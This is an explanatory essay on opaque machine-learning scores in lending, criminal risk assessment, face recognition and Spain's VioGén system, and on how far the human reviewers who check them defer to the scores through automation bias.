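# Opaque machine-learning decisions and automation bias in the people who review them

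## How machine scores and human reviewers share a decision

Banks, courts and police forces make many similar decisions about people, and many of these institutions now use a machine-learning model to score each case first. The person applying the score often cannot find out how the model produced it, which is called opacity. To guard against the model's mistakes, the institution usually appoints a reviewer, such as a loan officer, police officer, judge or border officer, who must accept or overrule the output before it takes effect. Psychologists who study how people work with such machines worry about automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Whether reviewers can catch the mistakes of a model they cannot inspect is a question for computer science, psychology and law.

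### From past cases to a score

An algorithm is, roughly, a computer program, and developers can give it knowledge in two main ways. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, starts with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Specialists had to supply the rules for these systems, which took time and money, and the rules fitted the messy real world badly. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples with known outcomes, and the program searches them for correlations between the features of a case and its outcome. These correlations make up the model.

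A lender's developers, for example, collect records of old loans. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time (income, existing debts, missed payments) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Training typically begins with arbitrary numerical weights on the inputs. The program computes a prediction for every old loan, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats until further adjustments stop helping. The developers then stop changing the weights. When someone new applies, the software runs her details through the same arithmetic and returns a number, the score. The simplest models multiply each input by its weight, add the products, and convert the total to a figure between 0 and 1, which a person could do on paper. Larger models run the inputs through thousands or millions of intermediate sums.

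A score's meaning depends on the labels used to train the model. If a credit model is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 applicants who score 0.12 will default. But labels can be flawed. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, trained on the school's earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had, so it performed well when measured against their decisions. Court tools have a related problem because the records behind them usually show new arrests rather than new crimes.

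### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn a score into a decision, someone must choose a threshold, the value at which the output changes from "approve" to "decline", or from "different people" to "match". Suppose a lender declines everyone whose predicted chance of default reaches the threshold. A false positive is an applicant who is declined but would have repaid, and a false negative is one who is approved and then defaults. If the lender raises the threshold, it turns away fewer good borrowers but lends to more bad ones, so it can't reduce both errors by changing the threshold alone.

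If a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default loses it L, lending at default probability p is profitable on average when (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently when p < G/(G + L). If the lender stands to gain £1,000 or lose £9,000, the threshold is 0.1. This calculation does not include the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a numerical template. Russell Webster explains on his website about drugs and crime that a similarity score indicates how alike two templates are. It is not the probability that the photographs show the same person. The scale also differs between products. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police set their live systems at 0.64, while Essex Police, which uses another supplier's software, chose 55.

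In 2024, Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold for face searches of the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, which tests such systems independently, had found that the searches were more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The higher threshold greatly reduced this disparity, but it also cut the share of searches that gave any potential match from 56% to 14%, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that false positives and successful matches had both fallen. The drop to 14% does not by itself show how many true identifications police lost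 for each false one the higher threshold prevented.

Error rates also depend on what one counts. In *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office gives the laboratory's results for the live system that London and South Wales use. The system has an 89% chance of flagging a person on the watchlist of people the police want to find. With 10,000 images on that list, it has at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of flagging somebody who is not on it. If 60,000 people walked past the camera and ten of them were on the list, officers would get about nine correct alerts and up to about ten false ones. About half the alerts could therefore be wrong, even though the system errs on a tiny fraction of faces.

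Field results can look much better than that. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* discusses a 2026 trial in which police in Western Australia reported more than 905,000 scans and 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. Those errors were only 0.0009% of the scans, but they were nearly 4% of the alerts, which are all the reviewer sees.

### Credit, risk and faces

In the credit case, the reviewer is a loan officer. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a simple version in which an AI system assesses a customer's credit and a bank employee uses that assessment to decide whether the customer can borrow. The officer's screen might show the application, a score or grade, and a suggested decision. With a false positive, the applicant loses the loan and whatever depended on it. The lender loses a profit it will never know about, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have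 repaid. A false negative costs the lender the unpaid balance and leaves the borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

In risk assessment, the reviewer is a judge, or a police officer deciding on custody. Two American tools recur in the research. COMPAS, a commercial product, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The Public Safety Assessment, a points table for use before trial, rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. The judge reads the ratings alongside the charge and the criminal record, and can depart from them. A rating that is too high may keep a defendant in jail and lead to the loss of a job or a home, while one that is too low may lead to the release of someone who then harms another person. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but a detained defendant has no chance to show that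 release would have been safe.

In a police face search, an officer submits an image from a crime scene, such as a still from a doorbell camera, and the software compares it with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones, called candidates. (A border gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph.) In England and Wales, a trained operator then decides whether any candidate is a match, and an investigating officer checks that decision against the other evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the database holds about 19 million custody images and is searched around 25,000 times a month. When the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches. That figure doesn't apply when the person in the image has never been in custody, because every candidate is then the wrong person.

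A false match harms someone unconnected to the case. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Eurasia Review reports that Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail in the United States after a false match linked her to bank fraud in Maryland, where her lawyers say she had never been. Reviewers can reject wrong candidates, but they can do little about a missed match, which leaves an offender at large, because the software never shows them the right face.

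### How much the person decides

Under full automation, the output takes effect without human review, as when a spam filter removes a message. A lender can run its credit model the same way. Other systems produce a recommendation that a person must approve. In Britain, live face recognition systems send an officer an alert with two images, and the officer decides whether they match and whether to approach the person. In looser arrangements, the score is one input among several. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit's police may use a face match as a lead but never as the sole basis for an arrest. The Home Office likewise classes database results as intelligence rather than evidence.

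Designers can also mix these arrangements within one system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person picks from the set. Restricting the person's choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks.

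Reviewers can erase these formal distinctions by how they work. A loan officer who approves every recommendation has turned the second arrangement into the first, and when a judge reads little besides the rating, it is in effect the only input.

### The review argument

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight broadly. It includes developers who watch for a decline in a model's performance over months and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. The reviewer works at what they call the real-time layer, on single outputs, before harm occurs. The case for trusting that layer seldom appears in full, but it needs something like these premises:

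1. The reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
2. The reviewer judges independently of the output.
3. The reviewer has the time, authority and incentive to overrule.
4. Correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

*Conclusion:* human review removes most of the model's errors.

An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Premise 1 concerns a skill that signal detection theory can measure. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who work with AI advice and separates two quantities. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to distinguish signal from noise, which here means telling wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence a person requires before overriding. If H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides, then d′ = z(H) − z(F)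 and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Two reviewers who are equally good at spotting errors can therefore override at very different rates, because one requires more evidence than the other.

The value of a second opinion depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the model's. In that case, if a model errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer working alone errs in 20%, both err in only 1%. The mistakes become related when the reviewer starts from the model's answer. They are also related when both judge the same blurred photograph, even if the reviewer can't see the model's score.

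For premise 3, Sterz and colleagues list what an overseer needs to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation (which belongs under premise 1), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power can be modest. With a tool that rates university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard a rating and report problems to the supplier. They rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention through hours of dull work. A person with fitting intentions wants to prevent the harm.

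Premise 4 is needed because a reviewer can overrule correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The two reviewers below have the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.3) and differ only in how much doubt they need before they overrule the model.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected (of 50) | Right outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
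| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules on strong doubt | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 39 |
| Overrules on slight doubt | 40 (80%) | 68 (about 7%) | 78 |

A more suspicious reviewer catches more of the model's errors but also overturns more correct outputs, and because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones, the total number of errors rises. Premise 4 rules out that outcome, but strictly it requires only that review reduce the total. To eliminate most of the errors, the reviewer must correct well over half of them and overturn very few correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding standard synergy, in which the reviewer intervenes on wrong outputs, leaves correct ones alone, and outperforms both the model and an unaided human.

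Much of the appeal of human review comes from the idea that people and models fail on different cases. Sterz and colleagues collect hopes from the literature, including that people judge unusual cases better and take more account of ethical and social norms. The argument can hold even if the reviewer is not the better judge overall, which matters because organisations often buy these systems to improve on the people who then review them. Human review also suits an organisation's budget, because the software searches millions of photographs and an officer has to look at only a few.

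Lawmakers have followed similar reasoning. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green (2021) analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit decisions made by machine alone, as in the European Union's data protection regulation, and an emphasis on human discretion, as in Canada's directive on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, the inspector Kathryn Stone ties continued public support for face searches to proof that "decisions are still subject to human judgment".

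The Home Office's public guide says that a trained officer always checks what the live system has found, and that this "makes it far less likely that the police will arrest the wrong person". The department gave a similar answer when the laboratory found that database searches were more likely, in some circumstances, to return wrong faces from certain demographic groups. It bought a new algorithm, but the old one was still in use when it published the findings. In the meantime, it said, checks by the operator and the investigating officer reduce the risk that the wrong person comes under investigation.

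## What makes a decision opaque

How opaque a decision is varies from person to person, and it can be opaque both to the people it is about and to those who apply the score. A developer may know every weight in a credit model while the loan officer sees only a grade and the applicant sees only a letter of refusal. A reviewer who doesn't know what went into a score has less information for judging whether it is right.

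### Four sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) divides opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring into three forms. The first is deliberate secrecy. A company may want to keep its formula from competitors, or an agency may fear that people will game a published rule, as spammers would if they knew how a filter worked. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code or a table of weights even when they have access to it. The third is complexity, which can prevent even experts from understanding a system.

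Complexity arises because training sets the weights, and no single weight in a deep neural network (a large model with many layers of intermediate sums) has a meaning a person could put into words. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that neither the operator nor the developer knows in advance what rule such a network will apply to an unfamiliar case. Training the same network from different starting weights can also produce a different model. Even simple rules become hard to follow when a program combines the predictions of hundreds of them.

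In all three forms, the person knows that a model was involved. Often people don't know, so undisclosed use should count as a fourth source of opacity. A prosecutor can present a witness who picked out the defendant's photograph and never mention that the photograph came from a face recognition search. When defence lawyers in New Jersey challenged such a search in a robbery case from 2019, they called it the first known and disclosed use of the technology in the state. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that little is known even now about how many of New Jersey's about 500 law enforcement agencies use it.

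Each source needs a different remedy, and each remedy leaves something unsolved.

| Source | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure, to everyone or to an expert under a court order | The formula may be too complex to follow |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Training, a plain-language account, or an independent expert | The person must trust the expert, and often pay for one |
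| Complexity | A simpler model, or else thorough testing of the complex one | Test results describe groups of cases, not a single case |
| Undisclosed use | A duty to tell people that a model was involved | Notice does not reveal how the model works |

Suppose a lender gives applicants ten points for each missed payment and five for each change of address in the past three years, and declines anyone who reaches thirty. The calculation is simple, but if the lender keeps the points table secret, a refused applicant cannot tell whether she just reached thirty or far exceeded it, or whether the lender counted an address she never lived at. Publishing the table would solve this.

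Now suppose another lender publishes every weight of its neural network online. Anyone can download the model and run it, but nobody can say in ordinary terms why it refused a particular person. Publication still has some value because outsiders can test the model by feeding it thousands of invented applicants, changing one detail at a time, and measuring how often it errs and for whom.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

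COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, is harder to classify. Its developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would understand it if they saw it. The news organisation ProPublica could not check the formula for race, so it tried to work out the tool's behaviour from its scores. It fitted a simple model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could produce the same pattern.

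Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in court. In 2013 police in Wisconsin found him driving a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to eluding an officer and no contest to driving the car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS ratings of high risk on all three scales, and the judge relied on them along with other material. Loomis received six years. He argued that using the ratings violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not examine the method behind them.

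In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Loomis, holding that judges could consider COMPAS within certain limits. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the company that sells the tool, stresses the court's finding that other, independent factors supported the scores, so COMPAS had not determined the sentence. The ruling also required officials to give sentencing judges a set of cautions. One of these, eDiscovery Daily reports, is that the developer has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores. Abrahamson added in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

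The caution is accurate, but a judge who learns that the weights are secret still cannot tell how far to discount the score. The finding about independent factors is more helpful, provided that the judge weighed those factors without relying on the score. Abrahamson's requirement makes that easier to check on appeal, though a judge can also write down good reasons for a conclusion prompted by the score.

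### What New Jersey defendants can find out

New Jersey's courts have gone further in cases about face recognition. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) concerned an armed robbery at a shop. A state intelligence centre ran a face recognition search on a still from the security footage and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York City's police, where an analyst took a new still, ran another search and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees later picked his photograph from a set of six. Arteaga denied the robbery and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

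His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the name and version of the software, its source code and error rates, any edits to the image, the contents of the database, and the analyst's training. The state supplied only the photograph that the software had matched, with its score, and a list of the leading candidates. The trial judge refused the other eleven items, reasoning that the software had merely contributed a photograph and the witnesses had made the identification.

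The appeal judges disagreed and ordered disclosure of everything. They reasoned that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the witnesses had no chance of picking the right one. The state objected that the defence was only speculating that the material would help. The judges answered that nobody, including them, could know whether it would help before seeing it.

One item on the list shows the limits of disclosure. The defence wanted the measurements and "nodal points" that the software used to describe a face, and the weight given to each. That request makes sense if the software measures the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose. If it is a deep neural network, as modern face recognition software usually is, the answer may be millions of numbers that don't correspond to any feature anyone could name. Disclosing them would end the secrecy but wouldn't make the software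 any less complex. The defence would learn more from the error rates and the edited photographs.

Three years later the state's highest court narrowed the ruling. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items are not a checklist for every case. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had searched with an Instagram profile photograph, and Miles ranked eighth of ten on one of the resulting lists. The state produced four pages of results, but the New Jersey State Police had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

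The court ordered the state to identify the software and its version, the database and the operator, and to disclose how well the software performed. The state also had to show how police had used the software, including the original photograph, any edits and the other candidates. The court said that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this basic information. To get source code and other proprietary material, a defendant must show a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer told the judges he didn't know how helpful the code would be, whereas an expert in the earlier case had explained why the defence needed to know about the model, its training data and its performance on the relevant group of people.

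EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) as requiring the state to disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case. That would deal with undisclosed use for people the state prosecutes, but it would not help someone whom officers question because of a face recognition search and then release, since no court orders disclosure to that person.

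### Rudin's case for readable models

Disclosure would be far more useful if the model were simple enough to read. Rudin argues that developers should usually build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that a person can follow the model from inputs to output without a separate explanation. One way a developer might do this is to limit the model to a few factors, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Another is to require that the predicted risk never fall as the number of missed payments rises.

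The argument begins with the harm done by mistakes that nobody can trace. One of Rudin's examples is a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that during the California wildfires of 2018, Google had replaced the government's air quality index with another company's proprietary model.

Developers often respond to such worries by keeping the complex model and adding a simpler one to explain it. Rudin next argues that these explanations are unreliable. One that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and one that matched it perfectly could replace it.

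Rudin's last premise is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as complex ones when the data are structured, that is, when they fit in a table whose columns (such as age, income and past convictions) each have a clear meaning. If so, a complex model usually has no advantage in accuracy to justify its opacity. She concludes that developers should use an interpretable model unless someone shows that a complex one is necessary.

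The evidence for that last premise is strongest in predicting reoffending. A program called CORELS, which searches data for short lists of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. Rudin reports that it predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that needs more than 130 pieces of information. This comparison covers only one product, and other complex models may be more accurate. But Rudin also cites comparisons between interpretable models and standard machine-learning methods in which the two were about equally accurate across many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending.

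Models may predict recidivism equally well partly because the outcome is so unpredictable. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends on chance, policing and events that no file contains, so every model may soon reach the same limit on accuracy. Credit could be different, since lenders hold long and detailed payment records. For credit, Rudin relies on a general finding that simple methods such as logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) usually perform about as well as deep networks and large collections of decision trees once developers have prepared structured data well. She adds that in her own work, which includes financial risk assessment, she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

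Her best illustration of why the gap closes is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

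Zerilli and colleagues are less optimistic and say that deep networks tend to outperform regression and decision trees. They and Rudin disagree less than it seems, since Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in some fields, such as image analysis. Even a small difference in accuracy can matter at scale. If a complex model is right one percentage point more often, a lender with 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 fewer mistakes with it. A lender can find out whether such a gap exists by training both kinds of model on the same old loans and comparing them on loans that neither has seen. Rudin complains that most developers never try. Companies also have little reason to, because it is hard to charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy.

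The premise does not hold for face images. The software receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and no single value is meaningful in the way that "two missed payments" is. The same spot may show a cheek in one picture and a wall in the next. Useful features have to be built from combinations of many values, which deep networks do well, so a developer cannot use a short table of factors instead. Rudin thinks that some kinds of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. For a police face search, the realistic ways to deal with this complexity are therefore thorough testing and evidence from outside the software.

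### Does it matter how a model works if it works?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that testing a model is often better than explaining how it works. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Doctors trust these drugs because patients who take them do better, and London thinks a diagnostic model that passes equally careful tests deserves the same trust.

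He adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they had a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved it false. People can make the same mistake with a readable model, because they tend to take the patterns they see in it for causes. And if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

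London discusses a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die, which was true in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma. London objects that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who needs care. He would therefore approve each model only for the task on which it has passed tests, try it on several datasets and in trials against existing practice, and keep checking it afterward.

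This is persuasive, but the pneumonia case also supports Rudin. A test against the hospital's records would have scored the network's predictions for asthma patients as correct, because the records contained the same pattern. People had to see what the model was doing before they could ask whether it suited the purpose. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends readable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

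The two positions conflict less than their slogans do. London opposes giving up accuracy for readability, and Rudin says that with structured data there is usually no accuracy to give up. London's main objection therefore applies to a particular set of data only if a readable model would be less accurate on it, and the objection is stronger the more accuracy would be lost.

London's argument is weaker outside medicine, because it depends on observing whether the model was right. A hospital eventually learns whether a patient had the disease. The records of lenders and courts have the gaps described earlier, so a model in these fields can pass every available test and still be wrong.

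### Are human judges any more transparent?

Zerilli and colleagues object that critics demand more of machines than of people. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker decides largely on the first few seconds and on how much he likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. If asked, the checker will give reasons, perhaps sincerely, but they may have little to do with why he made the decision. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

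People ask a judge for the reasons behind a decision, not for a description of her neurons. They mean everyday reasons, such as a woman saying she stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think that a machine should meet the same standard, for instance by showing which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. They criticise a House of Lords committee that wanted to bar systems with a substantial effect on people's lives unless the systems could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". They argue that this rule could keep better systems out of the fields where human decisions are worst. In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

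Zerilli and colleagues consider several reasons for treating machines more strictly than people. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too. That is true, but a supreme court publishes its reasons, and lawyers can attack them in the next case. Another reason is that society can punish or dismiss a person who decides badly. They answer that people need such threats only because they have motives that lead them astray. This answer overlooks the motives of the company that sells the model. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject the single standard and describe two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

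The comparison with judges answers the complaint about complexity, since brains are complicated too. But it does not justify secrecy, because a company could easily publish a points table it withholds, while a judge cannot publish the workings of her brain. It also does not justify undisclosed use, because a defendant at least knows that a judge sentenced him.

### An error in one person's file

Accuracy is measured across a group of cases. If a model is right 95% of the time, an applicant can't tell from that figure whether the decision about her is among the 5% that are wrong, or whether her file contains a stranger's unpaid loan.

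Such errors are probably common where a model needs many inputs. Rudin notes that typing mistakes in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided the outcome of bail hearings. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) on a form with 130 entries and about 2% on a form with two. Most mistakes will not change the rating, but a single one can lead to different treatment for two people with identical histories. A developer who tests the model on thousands of such forms will see slightly lower accuracy but will not learn whose form was wrong.

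A person can get this kind of error corrected without anyone understanding the model, as long as she knows that a model was used, can see the information it used about her, and can have the operator run it again with the right entry. A neural network can be rerun as easily as a points table. The obstacles are secrecy about the inputs and failure to disclose that a model was used.

Facts the model never considered are a harder problem. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but many may not know this. A judge who assumes the score covers it will leave it out, and one who knows it doesn't must still guess how much to adjust the score without knowing how it was calculated. A loan officer has the same difficulty when an applicant mentions that she starts a better-paid job next month. The officer can find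 income in a readable model, enter the new salary and see what changes, but may not know whether an opaque model counted income.

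## Why officials and lenders treat a score as the answer

Reviewers who cannot inspect a model can still reject its output, but many rarely do. Following the model makes sense if it is right more often than they are, but they would have reasons to follow even a worthless score. Agreeing is quicker, usually needs no explanation, and is likely to bring them less of the blame if the case ends badly. Spanish police officers have had all these reasons since 2007, when the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén, which estimates how likely a man who has abused his partner is to attack her again.

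### From questionnaire to protection in VioGén

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and fills in a form. In early 2025 the form had 35 questions, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025). The questions cover the violence, the man's access to weapons and mental health, and whether the woman has left him or is thinking about it. The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025). Until 2025 the total placed each woman at negligible, low, medium, high or extreme risk.

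A woman's risk level largely determines the protection she gets, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. Police may guard her around the clock at the extreme level, while at the lowest levels she mostly gets follow-up calls.

VioGén's formula is secret but does not seem complicated. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) reports that Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, called it a "simple algorithm" and declined to disclose it. Officers are therefore deferring to something like a lender's secret points table, so people can defer to a score even when it doesn't come from a complex model such as a neural network.

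### What a 95% acceptance rate shows

Critics of VioGén often say that officers accept its rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a group that studies the social effects of technology, takes this figure from work that Zurita Bayona published in 2014. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024, but they may have been repeating the earlier one. The ministry has revised the form at least three times since 2014, so the rate may have changed.

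Even a current figure would not prove that officers trust the software too much. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 women into those who need protection and those who don't, and gets 50 wrong. An officer who spots every mistake overrides 50 ratings and accepts 95%. An officer who overrides 50 ratings at random also accepts 95%, but on average corrects only two or three mistakes and makes 47 or 48 correct ratings wrong, leaving about 95 women with the wrong rating.

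Spain's rules may also inflate the figure. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, officers can raise the automatic score but, under the current protocol, cannot lower it. If the same rule applied in 2014, officers accepted some ratings that they thought were too high but could not lower. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the system influences police or courts.

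### What the homicide figures show

Between 2007 and 2024, men in Spain killed 990 women who were their current or former partners, and 247 of these women had a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose the 247 ratings. Reporters found 98 of them in a judicial agency's reports, and 55 of those were negligible or low, according to The Star. Some later accounts, including *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), give the figure as 55 of 247, which makes the tool look better than the evidence supports.

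The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also said homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed.

In 2024 about 83% of the active cases police had assessed were at the lowest risk levels. If the ratings had carried no information, about 81 of the 98 victims should have been at those levels too. Only 55 were, which suggests that the tool does separate higher risks from lower ones. The comparison is rough, since the deaths span many years and protection may have saved some women with high ratings. Still, more than half of the victims in the sample had ratings that brought the least protection.

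### When following the score is reasonable

The best reason to follow a score is the model's record of accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is wrong in 25%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 30% of cases. The model will be right and the reviewer wrong in 22.5% of all cases (0.9 × 0.25), and the reverse will be true in 7.5% (0.1 × 0.75), so the model is right in three out of four disagreements. A reviewer with no other information should follow the model.

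But a reviewer who always sides with the model corrects none of its mistakes, including the ones she would have caught. She needs a way to recognise the fourth disagreement, and the most useful sign is a relevant fact that the model did not have. The current Spanish protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), allows officers to raise a rating because of signs that the form's questions do not capture. Officers fill in the form, so they know what it asks, though not how much each answer counts.

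VioGén predicts further attacks better than chance, but only modestly. Catanzaro cites a 2017 study in which López Ossorio's team measured the system's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a further attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. VioGén scored between 0.658 and 0.8, which justifies giving its rating some weight, but the people who measured it also run the system.

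### Labels that look exact

Reviewers may also give a rating more weight because it looks precise. Sanz Gallardo argues that a closed category such as "low risk" turns a complicated situation into what looks like an exact result, which then carries more authority than an officer's professional intuition.

The risk categories are easy to misread. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an Interior Ministry book on how experts built the forms, a low, medium or high rating compares a woman with other women who have reported violence, so a low rating does not mean that her risk is low in the ordinary sense. About 14% of women rated low risk later reported further harm, as did about 8% of those rated negligible. A judge who sees only the word "negligible" is unlikely to assume a risk that high.

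The answers behind the rating may also be wrong or incomplete, so the software can add up the weights correctly and still give the wrong level. More than 80% of the women whom Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, often because they had to answer it while in shock. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that she repeatedly got a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and police guarded her around the clock.

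### Protection from blame

If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. A judge who followed a recommendation to release can cite it in their defense. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in Kentucky law to test whether this affects judges' decisions.

Judges there decided by phone, within minutes, whether a defendant had to put up money to leave jail. A court officer could tell them the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, which a simple points checklist rated as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so the law gave judges advice but no new prediction.

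In Albright's model, a judge demands money from a defendant when pM > qD. Here p is the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released, and M is the damage this would do to the judge's reputation. The chance that a demand for money keeps the defendant in jail is q, and D is how bad that would be for the judge. If the recommendation only conveyed information, decisions should stay the same, because judges already had the risk level and p would not change. If it protected judges from blame, M would fall and they would release more people.

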